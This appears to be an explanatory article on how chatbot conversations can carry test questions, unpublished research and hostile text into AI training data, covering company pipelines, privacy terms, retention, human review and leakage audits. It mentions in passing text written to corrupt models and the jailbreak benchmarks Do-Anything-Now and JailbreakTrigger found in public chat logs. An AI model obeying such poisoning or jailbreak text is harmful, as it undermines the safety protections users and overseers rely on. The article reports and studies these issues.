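# User conversations as a route for test questions, unpublished research and hostile content into AI training data

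## How a conversation can become training data

AI chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to fit an enormous body of writing. Some of the companies behind these products add users' conversations to that writing when they build the next model. Much of what people type is everyday material, but they also paste in questions from benchmarks (standard tests researchers use to compare models), unpublished research, and occasionally text they hope will corrupt any model trained on it. How much of this material shapes later models is an open question, because no outsider has traced it from a conversation to a finished model.

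A chemist might write 200 questions for a new benchmark and keep them off the web. To find out whether they are hard enough, she pastes them into the consumer version of a chatbot and points out its mistakes. Eight months later, the company behind the chatbot releases a new model, which gets thirty more of her questions right than the old one did. She can't tell from the score alone whether the new model is better at chemistry or the company trained it on her questions, in which case some of the thirty additional correct answers are recall.

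The second possibility is called contamination, which means that test questions, or close variants of them, are present in a model's training data. Most work on it concerns tests that leak through the open web. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) drew attention to another route, which they call indirect data leaking, and audited research papers for cases of it. In indirect data leaking, users submit test material to a product whose maker trains on user content. Keeping a test off the web doesn't prevent this, because the test leaks when someone runs it on the chatbot.

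Researchers define contamination more or less broadly. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) apply the word to a test's annotation guidelines and underlying texts as well as its labelled answers. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset of invented facts for studying memorization, informally defines contamination as a leak that inflates the score. It is better to separate the leak from its effect, because an example can be in the training data without changing what the model does, as Singh (2026) observes in *LeakScale*. Scores can also rise without any contamination when a developer trains on large numbers of similar questions in the same format, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls "benchmaxxing".

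### Where conversations enter training

Companies train a model in two main stages. Pretraining uses nearly all the text. The model processes trillions of words, mostly from the web, and adjusts its weights to get better at predicting what comes next. Post-training then uses far less data to shape how the model behaves. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or rank several of its answers, and the company turns the rankings into rewards. Post-training can also use feedback from users, such as thumbs up or down and choices between two answers, along with the conversations in which they gave it.

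OpenAI told four Canadian regulators that it post-trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in its early years, on text by human trainers and a "small subset" of users' conversations, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). It said that public web text made up more than 99% of the pretraining data. The regulators asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but the company declined, so this account relies on OpenAI's own statements.

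The chemist's 200 questions would be a negligible share of the trillions of words used in pretraining, but in a post-training set of, say, a million examples, they would be one in every 5,000.

Conversations with one model usually help to train a later one. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, the company ticked "No" for user interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. This is consistent with the release date, since GPT-6 Astra went on the EU market the day after OpenAI last updated the form. Someone who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI hadn't used user conversations to train the model.

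### Four routes

The most direct route is for a company to log conversations and train on them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full description of how Meta does this, covering fifteen generations of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each public release, Meta logged the traffic, removed what failed its privacy and safety checks, and thinned out near-identical prompts. A model then wrote several new replies to each remaining prompt, and a second model, trained to predict which reply people would prefer, scored them. If the best reply's score passed a threshold, Meta added that reply and its prompt to the training set. It did not keep the reply that the user had received. Few people will test Meta's characters on chemistry, since they are meant for entertainment, but a pipeline like this would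 carry the chemist's question into training nearly word for word and pair it with a machine-written answer, whether or not that answer was right.

Feedback can bring a conversation into training data that would otherwise exclude it. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, a chat may be used for training if the user reports feedback on it, for instance through the thumbs buttons, or has otherwise allowed its use. Users' written replies can be more useful for training than their clicks. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that just over a quarter of user messages retried an earlier request with some correction, clarification or complaint. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. They had a model rewrite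 the replies that users were unhappy with, then trained it to prefer the rewrites.

Jin and colleagues had no suitable real conversations about mathematics, so they simulated users who said only where a solution went wrong and never gave the right answer. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks still rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. A chemist who types "step two is wrong" provides a similar signal, even if she never pastes her answer key.

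Some conversations reach the training set through a human reader. Meta's annotators saw conversation histories from real traffic, ranked alternative replies and rewrote poor ones. OpenAI's trainers, who include staff and contractors, write queries along with ideal answers, and the company warns users that people may review their chats. An annotator who has just read a dozen attempts at the chemist's question about reaction mechanisms might well write a new one that tests the same step in almost entirely different words, though this is not a documented case.

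The last route is the open web. Users post conversations or share links to them, and researchers gather chats into datasets. Any developer can then collect these conversations, including companies whose products the chemist has never used. Her opt-out with the original company does not apply to them. Sainz and colleagues list ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, among the datasets that developers use in post-training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports training models on the English conversations in WildChat, another chat dataset. There were 384,336 of them after near-duplicates were removed, and some were held back for testing. Anthropic lists public datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace among its sources, and OpenAI lists sharing services and community sites among those it crawls, but neither company names a chat dataset.

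### Five stages

A question goes through the same five stages whichever route it takes: someone pastes it into a conversation, the conversation is eligible for training under the company's terms and the user's settings, the company selects it, it passes the filters, and the model learns something from it. The order of selection and filtering varies (Meta filtered first), and a question can drop out at any stage.

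Whether a conversation can be used for training depends mostly on the product and its settings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, for example, the company may train on an individual's ChatGPT conversations unless that person opts out, but does not train on business customers' conversations by default.

Only a small share of conversations is likely to be selected for training. Nie and colleagues call it infeasible to use all of Meta's daily traffic, and the Canadian findings also refer to a "small subset". The selection is not random, and some of Meta's rules would make the chemist's questions less likely to be chosen while others would make them more likely. The pipeline removes prompts that are close in meaning, so a set of 200 questions in one format on one subject would probably lose some. But when Meta chose prompts for reinforcement learning,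 the part of post-training that works through rewards, it favoured those on which the model's replies scored badly or unevenly, as they tend to on good test questions.

Most filters would not remove a chemistry question. De-identification removes only names and other personal details from a text. OpenAI now runs its own de-identification tool on the conversations it uses in post-training, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Decontamination, which searches the training data for test questions and removes the matches, could catch the question, but a company can only search for questions it knows to be test questions. It can easily include a famous benchmark in the search, but the chemist's question is unpublished and looks in the logs like a customer asking about chemistry.

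What the model learns depends partly on where the question sits in the training example. A common arrangement, which Singh also uses, corrects the model only on the reply and treats the user's message as given, so the model practices answering the question but not reciting it. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes models that learn to write the user's side of the conversation. These models learn to produce the pasted question itself.

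The most visible result is memorization, which is a model's retention of specific training text. It shows when the model reproduces the text or treats it measurably differently from unseen text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* documents an extreme case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu that has only been through pretraining. Given one problem from HumanEval, a well-known programming test, the model solved it and then wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions and a typo ("examble") from the original. Across the experiment, it reproduced 96% of the test in this way. Nothing connects that leak to users' conversations. Balloccu and colleagues also point out that training on leaked data can make a comparison unfair well before a model can repeat the data word for word.

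### Why chat text is harder to screen than web text

Decontamination commonly uses string matching, in which software looks for passages in the training data that share long runs of characters or words with a known test. This works reasonably well on web pages that reproduce a benchmark in its original form, but users seldom enter test items unchanged. Balloccu and colleagues note that users surround the items with instructions, cut them short, or alter them on purpose to see how the model handles the change. The chemist might drop a diagram, turn a multiple-choice question into an open one, and begin the prompt with "You are an expert in organic synthesis." Singh adds that exact matching also misses translations.

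*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) mentions paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussion as material that can point a model to the right answer even after every exact copy of the question has been removed. Chat logs contain a lot of discussion. If the chemist writes "No, it's the second product, because the bulky base can't reach the inner hydrogen", her message gives the answer and the reasoning without using any of the question's wording.

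Users sometimes paste the answers into the chat too. Researchers do this when they show the chatbot a few solved examples before the real question, or when they ask it to grade another system's output against the official solution. Balloccu and colleagues regard this as the worst kind of leak. They also argue that a question without its answer is more useful for training when it appears in a chat than on a web page, because the user has included instructions for the task. They cite an earlier experiment in which training on task text with instructions improved performance even without the correct labels. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a company's real chat logs.

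A 2024 paper concluded that companies were unlikely to be able to exclude leaked benchmarks effectively, especially at scale. Meta's pipeline gives some reason for more optimism about detecting reworded questions. It compares prompts from production traffic by meaning, using numerical summaries of each text. The same technique could flag a paraphrased benchmark question, though it would also flag innocent questions on the same topic. It would not help with an unpublished test, because there would be nothing to compare prompts against.

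### What looks like training and is not

Suppose the chemist corrects the chatbot on question 12, and it later gets question 40 right. The product feeds the earlier part of the conversation back into the model each time she sends a message, so her correction is part of the input for question 40. The model's weights have not changed, so a new chat would start without the correction.

Some products, however, have a memory feature, which stores notes about a user, or passages from old chats, and inserts them into that user's later conversations. The chemist's correction can therefore reappear months later, but only in her own account. OpenAI's description of its Temporary Chat mode treats history, memory and training as separate functions, promising that a temporary chat does not appear in the user's history, does not use or create memories, and is not used for training. Memory can spoil the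 chemist's experiment even without contamination of the training data. If she tests the new model from her old account with the feature on, notes from the first round may be in the input.

Web search can also be mistaken for training. A chatbot with search fetches pages when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them. If the chemist had posted her questions and solutions on a public page, a model that had never trained on them could still look them up. A score is evidence about training only if the tester has turned off search and memory.

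The difference also matters to anyone who wants a text removed. A user can delete a stored memory, and a site owner can take down a page, but OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that making a model unlearn particular information is not currently feasible. It instead blocks personal details from ChatGPT's output and filters them from future training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a model keeps no copies of the sentences it processes, only learned weights. But the recited HumanEval problems show that weights can be enough to reproduce a text, including its typing errors.

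## What companies say they do with conversations

A company's terms determine whether it can train on a user's conversations. They are better evidence of what the company excludes from training than of what it uses. Customers and regulators can hold a company to a promise not to train on business customers' data, but a statement that it "may" train on consumer chats is accurate whether it uses half of them or none.

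King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, made the fullest comparison of these documents. They coded 28 policies, notices and FAQs by hand, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies train on consumer chats by default and typically exempt enterprise customers. Their evidence for default training is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training. They relied instead on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, and their table marks Amazon's default as "not specified". They also found the information scattered. They had to read six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, and for nearly every company they found practices on product pages that were missing from the main privacy policy.

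### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's policy allows it to train on individuals' ChatGPT and Codex conversations unless they opt out. Depending on the user's settings, this can include the model's replies and any images or files, according to another OpenAI help page. The opt-out applies to new conversations, and OpenAI makes no matching promise there about old ones, so the chemist has no such assurance if she finds the setting only after running her 200 questions. Codex has a separate control for the full environments it works in, which the ChatGPT setting does not affect. OpenAI also changes the list of products. In March 2026, it named ChatGPT, Sora and Operator in the same place, but not Codex.

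The simplest way to keep a single ChatGPT conversation out of training data is to use a temporary chat, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and the account's training setting applies. OpenAI's help pages are currently inconsistent about memory. According to one, temporary chats don't use memories, but according to another, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users choose at the start between an unpersonalized chat and a personalized one that can draw on existing memories. The unpersonalized chat is the better choice for the chemist when she tests a model.

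OpenAI's default exclusion of business customers also covers its education and healthcare workspaces and its API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. Organizations can opt in, and some receive free usage in return, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. An organization's owner can share evaluations, fine-tuning data (examples for further training of a customer's own version of a model), or all the traffic from chosen projects. OpenAI processes up to seven shared evaluations a week for free. Some customers also get 250,000 or a million free tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure usage) a day on the larger models, depending on their tier, and ten times as many on the smaller ones. OpenAI says the shared data will "inform future evaluation and training of models".

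If each of the chemist's 200 questions came to 1,000 tokens with its answer, the whole set would fit within the smallest daily allowance. A university group with little money might well accept the offer, and would then give OpenAI its benchmark through the product that researchers tend to consider the safe one. OpenAI does ask customers not to share confidential or proprietary data this way.

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly opted in, but this changed in the autumn of 2025. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company announced that it would ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The permission covers only chats that a user starts or resumes after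 the change. It doesn't cover the commercial products, which include Claude for Work, the government and education versions, and the API. If users agree, Anthropic keeps their data for up to five years, compared with 30 days if they don't.

Anthropic refers to users who "choose to allow" training, but King and colleagues count the arrangement as an opt-out, and Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic would train on chats unless users opted out. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, has a superseded copy of Anthropic's privacy policy with the words "unless you opt out through your account settings". Whether users must opt in or opt out matters because people tend to leave defaults alone. Anthropic does not say in these documents what share of its users allow training, so the effect on the number of eligible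 conversations is unknown. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 kept users' control over training and mostly added detail about connected apps, identity checks and research studies.

Anthropic never trains on incognito chats. It also leaves out raw content that Claude fetches through connectors such as Google Drive, but not text that a user copies into the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The chemist is therefore better off letting Claude open her question file through a connector than pasting from it. This may protect her questions less than it seems to, because Claude often repeats a question while answering it, and its replies are part of the conversation.

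### Google, Microsoft, GitHub and Meta

In Google's Gemini app, a setting called Keep activity controls both chat history and training. While it is on, Google saves chats for 18 months by default and may train on them. If users turn it off, Google stores their future chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the users send feedback, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. They also lose some features, including the connection to Google Workspace and the agent that carries out tasks in a remote browser, which gives people who use Gemini for serious work a reason to leave the setting on.

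Google may also process Gemini chats to create anonymized data for improving its services, and no Gemini setting controls this use. The data could be only usage statistics, but it could also include the full text of something like a chemistry question, which contains no personal information to remove.

By default, Google does not train on Gemini data from business-managed Workspace accounts, according to BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats*. Administrators of these accounts choose how long to keep conversations, from three months to indefinitely.

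Microsoft trains on conversations with its consumer Copilot unless the user opts out. DeleteMe, a company that sells data-removal services, lists these exceptions: people who haven't signed in, signed-in users under 18, work and school accounts, and everyone in six countries, including Brazil and South Korea. When King and colleagues read Microsoft's terms, the company also excluded the contents of uploaded files, while Google allowed itself to train on them. Test questions uploaded to Copilot as a PDF would therefore have been safer than the same text typed into the prompt box.

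On April 24, 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, changed the terms for its own assistant, also called Copilot. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it now trains on inputs, outputs, code snippets and the surrounding context from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. It may share this data with Microsoft, subject to the same opt-out, but not with outside model providers for their own training. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt.

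GitHub promises not to train on code stored "at rest" in a private repository. It says it chose that phrase deliberately, because Copilot processes code from private repositories when someone is using it there, and that code can be used for training. The promise therefore covers a coding benchmark's hidden tests in a private repository only until someone opens the file with Copilot running.

Meta gave users the least control of the companies whose terms King and colleagues could determine. It reserved the right to train on chats with its assistant, offered no clear way to opt out, and set no fixed limit on how long it kept them. Nie and colleagues describe a pipeline in which Meta does train on user chats, at least those with its entertainment characters.

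The Meta and Amazon rows in the table describe the terms of May 2025.

| Product | Default | Opt-out | Exceptions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, individual accounts | May train | Settings or privacy portal; new conversations | Temporary chats stay out; a rating can bring a conversation in | Until deletion, then up to 30 days, unless de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons |
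| ChatGPT for organizations; OpenAI API | No training | Not needed | The organization can opt in | Workspace policy can set it for ChatGPT |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, with Claude Code | May train if the setting is on | Settings; old and new chats, for future training | Incognito chats and raw connector content stay out; ratings and safety flags can bring a chat in | Up to 5 years with training on, otherwise 30 days; up to 2 years after a flag |
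| Gemini, personal accounts | May train | Turn off Keep activity; future chats | Temporary chats stay out; feedback can bring in a day of chats | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years after human review |
| Gemini, business accounts | No training | Not needed | None listed | Administrator decides |
| Microsoft Copilot, personal accounts | May train | Settings; future conversations | Minors, signed-out users and six countries stay out | 18 months by default |
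| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | May train | Settings; future data | Stored private code stays out; private code in active use does not | No period announced |
| Meta AI | May train | No clear route | Private messages stay out | No fixed limit |
| Amazon Nova | May train, by on-screen notice | Not specified | Not specified | Indefinite |

### Ratings and safety flags

Users who have opted out of training can still make a conversation available for it by rating an answer. When a ChatGPT user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may also train on the entire conversation, which it stores for up to five years, but it doesn't combine it with the user's other chats.

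Google collects more when someone with Keep activity off submits feedback: the last 24 hours of that person's chats, along with any uploads and any data from connected apps in them. If the chemist has opted out everywhere and puts her 200 questions to each chatbot in one afternoon, split evenly across ten chats, one thumbs-down exposes the 20 questions in that chat on ChatGPT but all 200 on Gemini. Testers are also more likely than most users to give a thumbs-down, since they know the right answers and notice the mistakes.

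Anthropic makes another exception for conversations that its systems flag for safety review. It may analyze these, and train models for its Safeguards team on them, even if the user has not allowed training. The stated purpose is to detect violations of its usage policy, which is narrower than training the next Claude. But hostile text and test questions about dangerous biology are among the material most likely to be flagged. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and the scores that its classifiers assign them for up to seven.

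A company can store conversations without training on them. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required all prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule applies even to organizations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic otherwise stores nothing after answering, although some of these organizations qualify for an exemption. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. It did not present the change as permission to train on the stored data.

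### The people who read the chats

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026, based on leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, in some cases whole ones, and to rate and critique the replies. Part of their job was to make ChatGPT flatter its users less and stop talking about itself as if it were human. These tasks have little to do with subjects such as chemistry, but contractors still have to read a user's question to rate the reply.

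The contractors do not see usernames. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of the user's stored memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. The chemist's summary might mention that she is writing a benchmark. An attentive reviewer could then recognize her questions as test questions, but only if reviewers had been asked to look for them.

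Even with hundreds of contractors reading, the chance that one of them reads any particular ChatGPT conversation is clearly small. If 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day for 250 days a year, they would read 12.5 million, or about one for every seventy of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. Both the headcount and the pace are guesses.

When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the story came out. Constantin notes that the EU's highest court had ruled a year earlier that a company must tell people about such sharing when it collects their data, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. OpenAI states on one of its current help pages that authorized staff and service providers may read content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. They may still read an opted-out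 user's content to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters.

Other companies also use human readers. Anthropic told 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that it has people review chats to improve its models, and Constantin writes that this applies to users who switch the setting on. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Human review is worse for a benchmark than simple logging. If a reviewer who knows some chemistry corrects the answer to question 12, the training data may end up with both the question and its solution, even though the chemist who asked it never typed the solution.

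### What de-identification removes and leaves

Companies de-identify conversations in several ways. The simplest is to unlink a conversation from the user's account. Anthropic does this automatically before it uses a chat, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, and Google does it before sending chats to outside reviewers. Removing personal details from the text itself takes more work. Microsoft told its users that it removes names, phone numbers, addresses, email addresses and device identifiers before training, and King and colleagues found no other company that was as specific. Anthropic promises tools that "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", and GitHub de-identifies or aggregates data "when possible".

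These methods miss some identifying information. OpenAI says its model, Privacy Filter, can overlook uncommon identifiers and remove too little when the context is limited. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

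A filter that removed all personal information would still leave in the chemist's questions and answers, a lemma from an unpublished proof, or a paragraph that someone wrote to corrupt a model.

De-identification makes an author harder to identify, but it can also make such content harder to withdraw. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. Google keeps chats for up to three years if its reviewers have read them, even if the user deletes them, because they are no longer connected to the account.

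### Why opting out does not undo training

Suppose the chemist pastes her questions in March, the company starts training on them in April, she opts out in May, and the model comes out in the autumn. Under Anthropic's terms, opting out keeps both her old and new chats out of future training, but her data stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. Deleting the chat wouldn't remove it from those runs or models either. GitHub promises only to stop collecting data from the moment a user opts out.

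An engineer can't simply delete question 12 from a trained model, because it isn't stored in one place. Each training example slightly changes an enormous number of weights, and later examples change the same weights again. The dependable way to remove the question is to retrain the model without it, which no company is likely to do for one user. Regulators have faced the same problem. King and colleagues describe three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission acted against companies for training AI systems on personal information and required them to delete the algorithms as well as the data.

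An early opt-out can therefore keep a chat out of many more training runs than a late one. When Anthropic stores a chat for five years, the chat is available for every training run the company starts in that time. A user who opts out after one year may still keep her chat out of runs that start in the remaining four.

### What "may use" leaves open

No company states in these terms how many conversations it trains on or how it chooses them. A company with permission to train on the chats of hundreds of millions of people could be using ten million of those chats, or ten thousand.

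Model cards and system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, would be a natural place for such figures. King and colleagues point out that these documents are optional, have no standard format, and don't have to disclose where the training data came from. The EU's training-content forms are more useful because they concern a particular model. On the form for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered "Yes" to user interactions with its other products, which confirms that it used them, not just that it may have. The answer doesn't show how many conversations were used.

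The companies give some reasons for wanting the data. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* cites the colloquial phrases and local references that models can pick up from Copilot conversations, as well as aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub reports that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages after it trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees, which it did before turning to its customers' data. It did not say how large the increase was or how much data it used.

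## How much test material users paste, and how much could get through

Outsiders don't have the companies' figures on how many conversations are selected for training, so they have counted what users paste. Their sources are public chat logs and research papers, which usually describe how a chatbot was tested. Estimating how many pasted questions end up in a training set still requires guesses about selection and filtering, and the guess about selection matters more.

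### The audit of early ChatGPT papers

Balloccu and colleagues searched five databases and the proceedings of major conferences for work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from ChatGPT's release in late November 2022 to early October 2023. They found 255 papers and excluded 43 that were opinion pieces or contained no evaluation. In 90 of the remaining 212, the researchers had used ChatGPT's web interface, and OpenAI's terms allowed the company to train on those conversations. Balloccu and colleagues calculated that these researchers had entered 4,714,753 benchmark samples from 263 datasets. A sample is one entry in a dataset, such as a question or a film review to classify.

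Only a small part of that total is clearly test material. Researchers usually divide a dataset into a training set, a development set for tuning and a test set for the final score. About 5.6% of the samples, or roughly 260,000, came from test or development sets, and 0.6% came from training sets. The other 93.8% came from datasets that the auditors treated as a whole because the papers didn't name a part. If researchers did paste those datasets whole, they pasted the test sets too, and 260,000 is too low.

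When a paper didn't mention sampling, the audit assumed that researchers had given ChatGPT the whole dataset, which they probably didn't always do. The audit's total works out at about 52,000 samples per paper, more than anyone would paste by hand. Balloccu and colleagues, who did the audit, say that unofficial programs such as revChatGPT soon let researchers feed the web interface automatically, and that many of the papers mention using one, so the large counts are possible. But in many of the papers they reviewed, researchers had tested ChatGPT on only 10 to 50 examples. Some gave the full size of a dataset up front and disclosed the much smaller sample in a footnote or an appendix. Without that disclosure, the audit would have counted the whole dataset as leaked.

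The audit placed just over half of the datasets in its top category, with more than 95% leaked, and a quarter in its lowest, with less than 5% leaked. The counting rule may partly explain why so many datasets were in the top category.

The auditors found no sign that any of the researchers had opted out of training. This is weak evidence, since few people would mention a privacy setting in a paper. An opt-out would remove all of that paper's samples from the count. Eighteen datasets appeared in more than one paper, and for each the auditors assumed that the largest leak included all the smaller ones. This assumption matters less, because adding the leaks up separately barely changed the total. But merging the leaks hides how many times researchers pasted the same question, and repeated pasting raises the chance that at least one copy gets selected.

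The audit also doesn't count leaks from unpublished experiments, trial prompts that researchers type before the real run, or data sent to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API before March 2023, when the company's policy still allowed training on it.

On March 1, 2023, OpenAI released an API for ChatGPT, and its policy was no longer to train on API data by default. Most of the papers that leaked test data date from before the release. Use of the web interface dropped quickly afterwards, but many researchers kept using it until September, some because it was free. Balloccu and colleagues suspect that others didn't know about the data policy or didn't mind it.

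The 4.7 million figure therefore covers ChatGPT's first ten months, and projecting it forward would be a mistake. A researcher with 10,000 questions now has good reason to use an API. Pasting by hand makes more sense for small tests like the chemist's, and the audit found many of those too, often written as exams in medicine, physics, psychology or law. The researchers who wrote them had not published all of them. Balloccu and colleagues note that OpenAI may be the only other organization that has the unpublished questions.

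### Test questions in public chat logs

Public chat logs record what people typed, which would otherwise have to be inferred from methods sections. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations with 25 models. They logged these between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could try models and compare them side by side. They warned that the log might contain questions from the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks.

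*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI post-trained a family of open models, and gives figures for how much of the developers' own test suite appeared in public datasets. The developers searched these datasets before choosing training data, checking the users' side of each conversation for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in a test question. They counted a question as present if such runs in a single conversation covered more than half of its tokens. They listed every dataset in which they found more than 5% of a test.

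| Benchmark | Content | Share found in LMSYS-Chat-1M | Share found in WildChat's GPT-4 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 10.3% | 5% or less |
| AGIEval English | Admission and licensing exams | 18.7% | 5% or less |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 8.9% | 5% or less |
| HumanEval | Programming | 17.7% | 5% or less |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning puzzles | 10.6% | 5% or less |
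| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 9.2% | 5% or less |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended instructions | 46.5% | 5% or less |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 9.4% | 5% or less |
| JailbreakTrigger | Attempts to get around safety training | 75.0% | 9.0% |
| Do-Anything-Now | Attempts to get around safety training | 90.3% | 54.0% |

These percentages are shares of the test, not of the log. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 17.7% means that 29 of them turned up somewhere in a million conversations.

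The two logs differ so much partly because of who used the services. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their visitors as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. When they sorted a sample of the prompts into twenty topics, two contained many prompts built on one template, which someone had probably submitted with a script. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a later analysis of the same log, describes the conversations as evaluation sessions. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the logs, which attracts different users. Size also explains some of the gap, because the GPT-4 part of WildChat has only about 241,000 conversations, and a smaller log will contain less of any test.

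The matching method wrongly counts a mathematics problem as present even if the user changed the numbers, and it misses a question that the user reworded. The developers also tried comparing texts by meaning, but they couldn't reliably tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject.

A match also doesn't show who copied from whom. The Do-Anything-Now test comes from a study of jailbreak prompts (texts written to get a model to ignore its safety rules) that were already circulating. Its high overlap with both logs could mean that the test-makers and the users drew on the same prompts.

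*Tulu 3* concluded that logs of real use are likely to overlap with existing tests, and advised cleaning them before training. It left LMSYS-Chat-1M out of its own training data. It kept WildChat but removed the conversations that matched safety tests, which made up 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 portion. A few popular jailbreak prompts, pasted repeatedly, could account for most of those matches.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still cites the findings of *Tulu 3*, which is now two years old. The textbook also lists both web pages and users' questions to models as sources of contamination.

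Conversations about images seem to contain fewer test questions. For *VisionArena* (2024), a dataset of 230,000 chats in which users showed pictures to models, researchers compared users' questions with four benchmarks by meaning. They found 47 matches with MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images (0.4% of the test), 23 with a harder version of it (1.3%), and none with the other two benchmarks. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in *Tulu 3*, which used a different method, but an overlap of around 1% in one log and 10% or more in another suggests that the number of test questions in a log depends heavily on what the service is for.

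### Conversations behind shared links

Most chat products let users share a conversation through a web link. In 2025, many people learned that search engines could find these pages. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, apparently without the users' knowledge. An early count of indexed ChatGPT chats was just over 4,500. OpenAI had asked users to opt in and warned them that their chats could appear in search results, but it withdrew the feature after press coverage.

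404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* soon reported a larger count for ChatGPT. A researcher had scraped nearly 100,000 indexed conversations, including what appeared to be the texts of nondisclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported a similar find on the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages. The two counts shouldn't be added together, because the same shared chat can be in both a search index and the archive.

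The problem came back in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared Claude conversations, including programming chats and work notes (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a directory of shared chats, and that other services may archive whatever users make public. The search phrase soon stopped working, but many of the pages stayed online.

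In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a dataset from the web pages of shared chats. They searched the Internet Archive for addresses in the format each company uses for these pages, and retrieved 142,808 conversations from five products, including 102,740 from ChatGPT and 946 from Claude. They published the conversations with personal details removed, and they continue to collect newly shared chats.

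If the chemist sends a co-author a link to the chat containing her 20 hardest questions and the archive saves the page, her questions could end up in a dataset like this one. This route is rare, since a few hundred thousand pages are very little compared with the traffic of a large chatbot. The counts of shared chats don't separate test questions or manuscripts from everything else.

### How public logs differ from ordinary use

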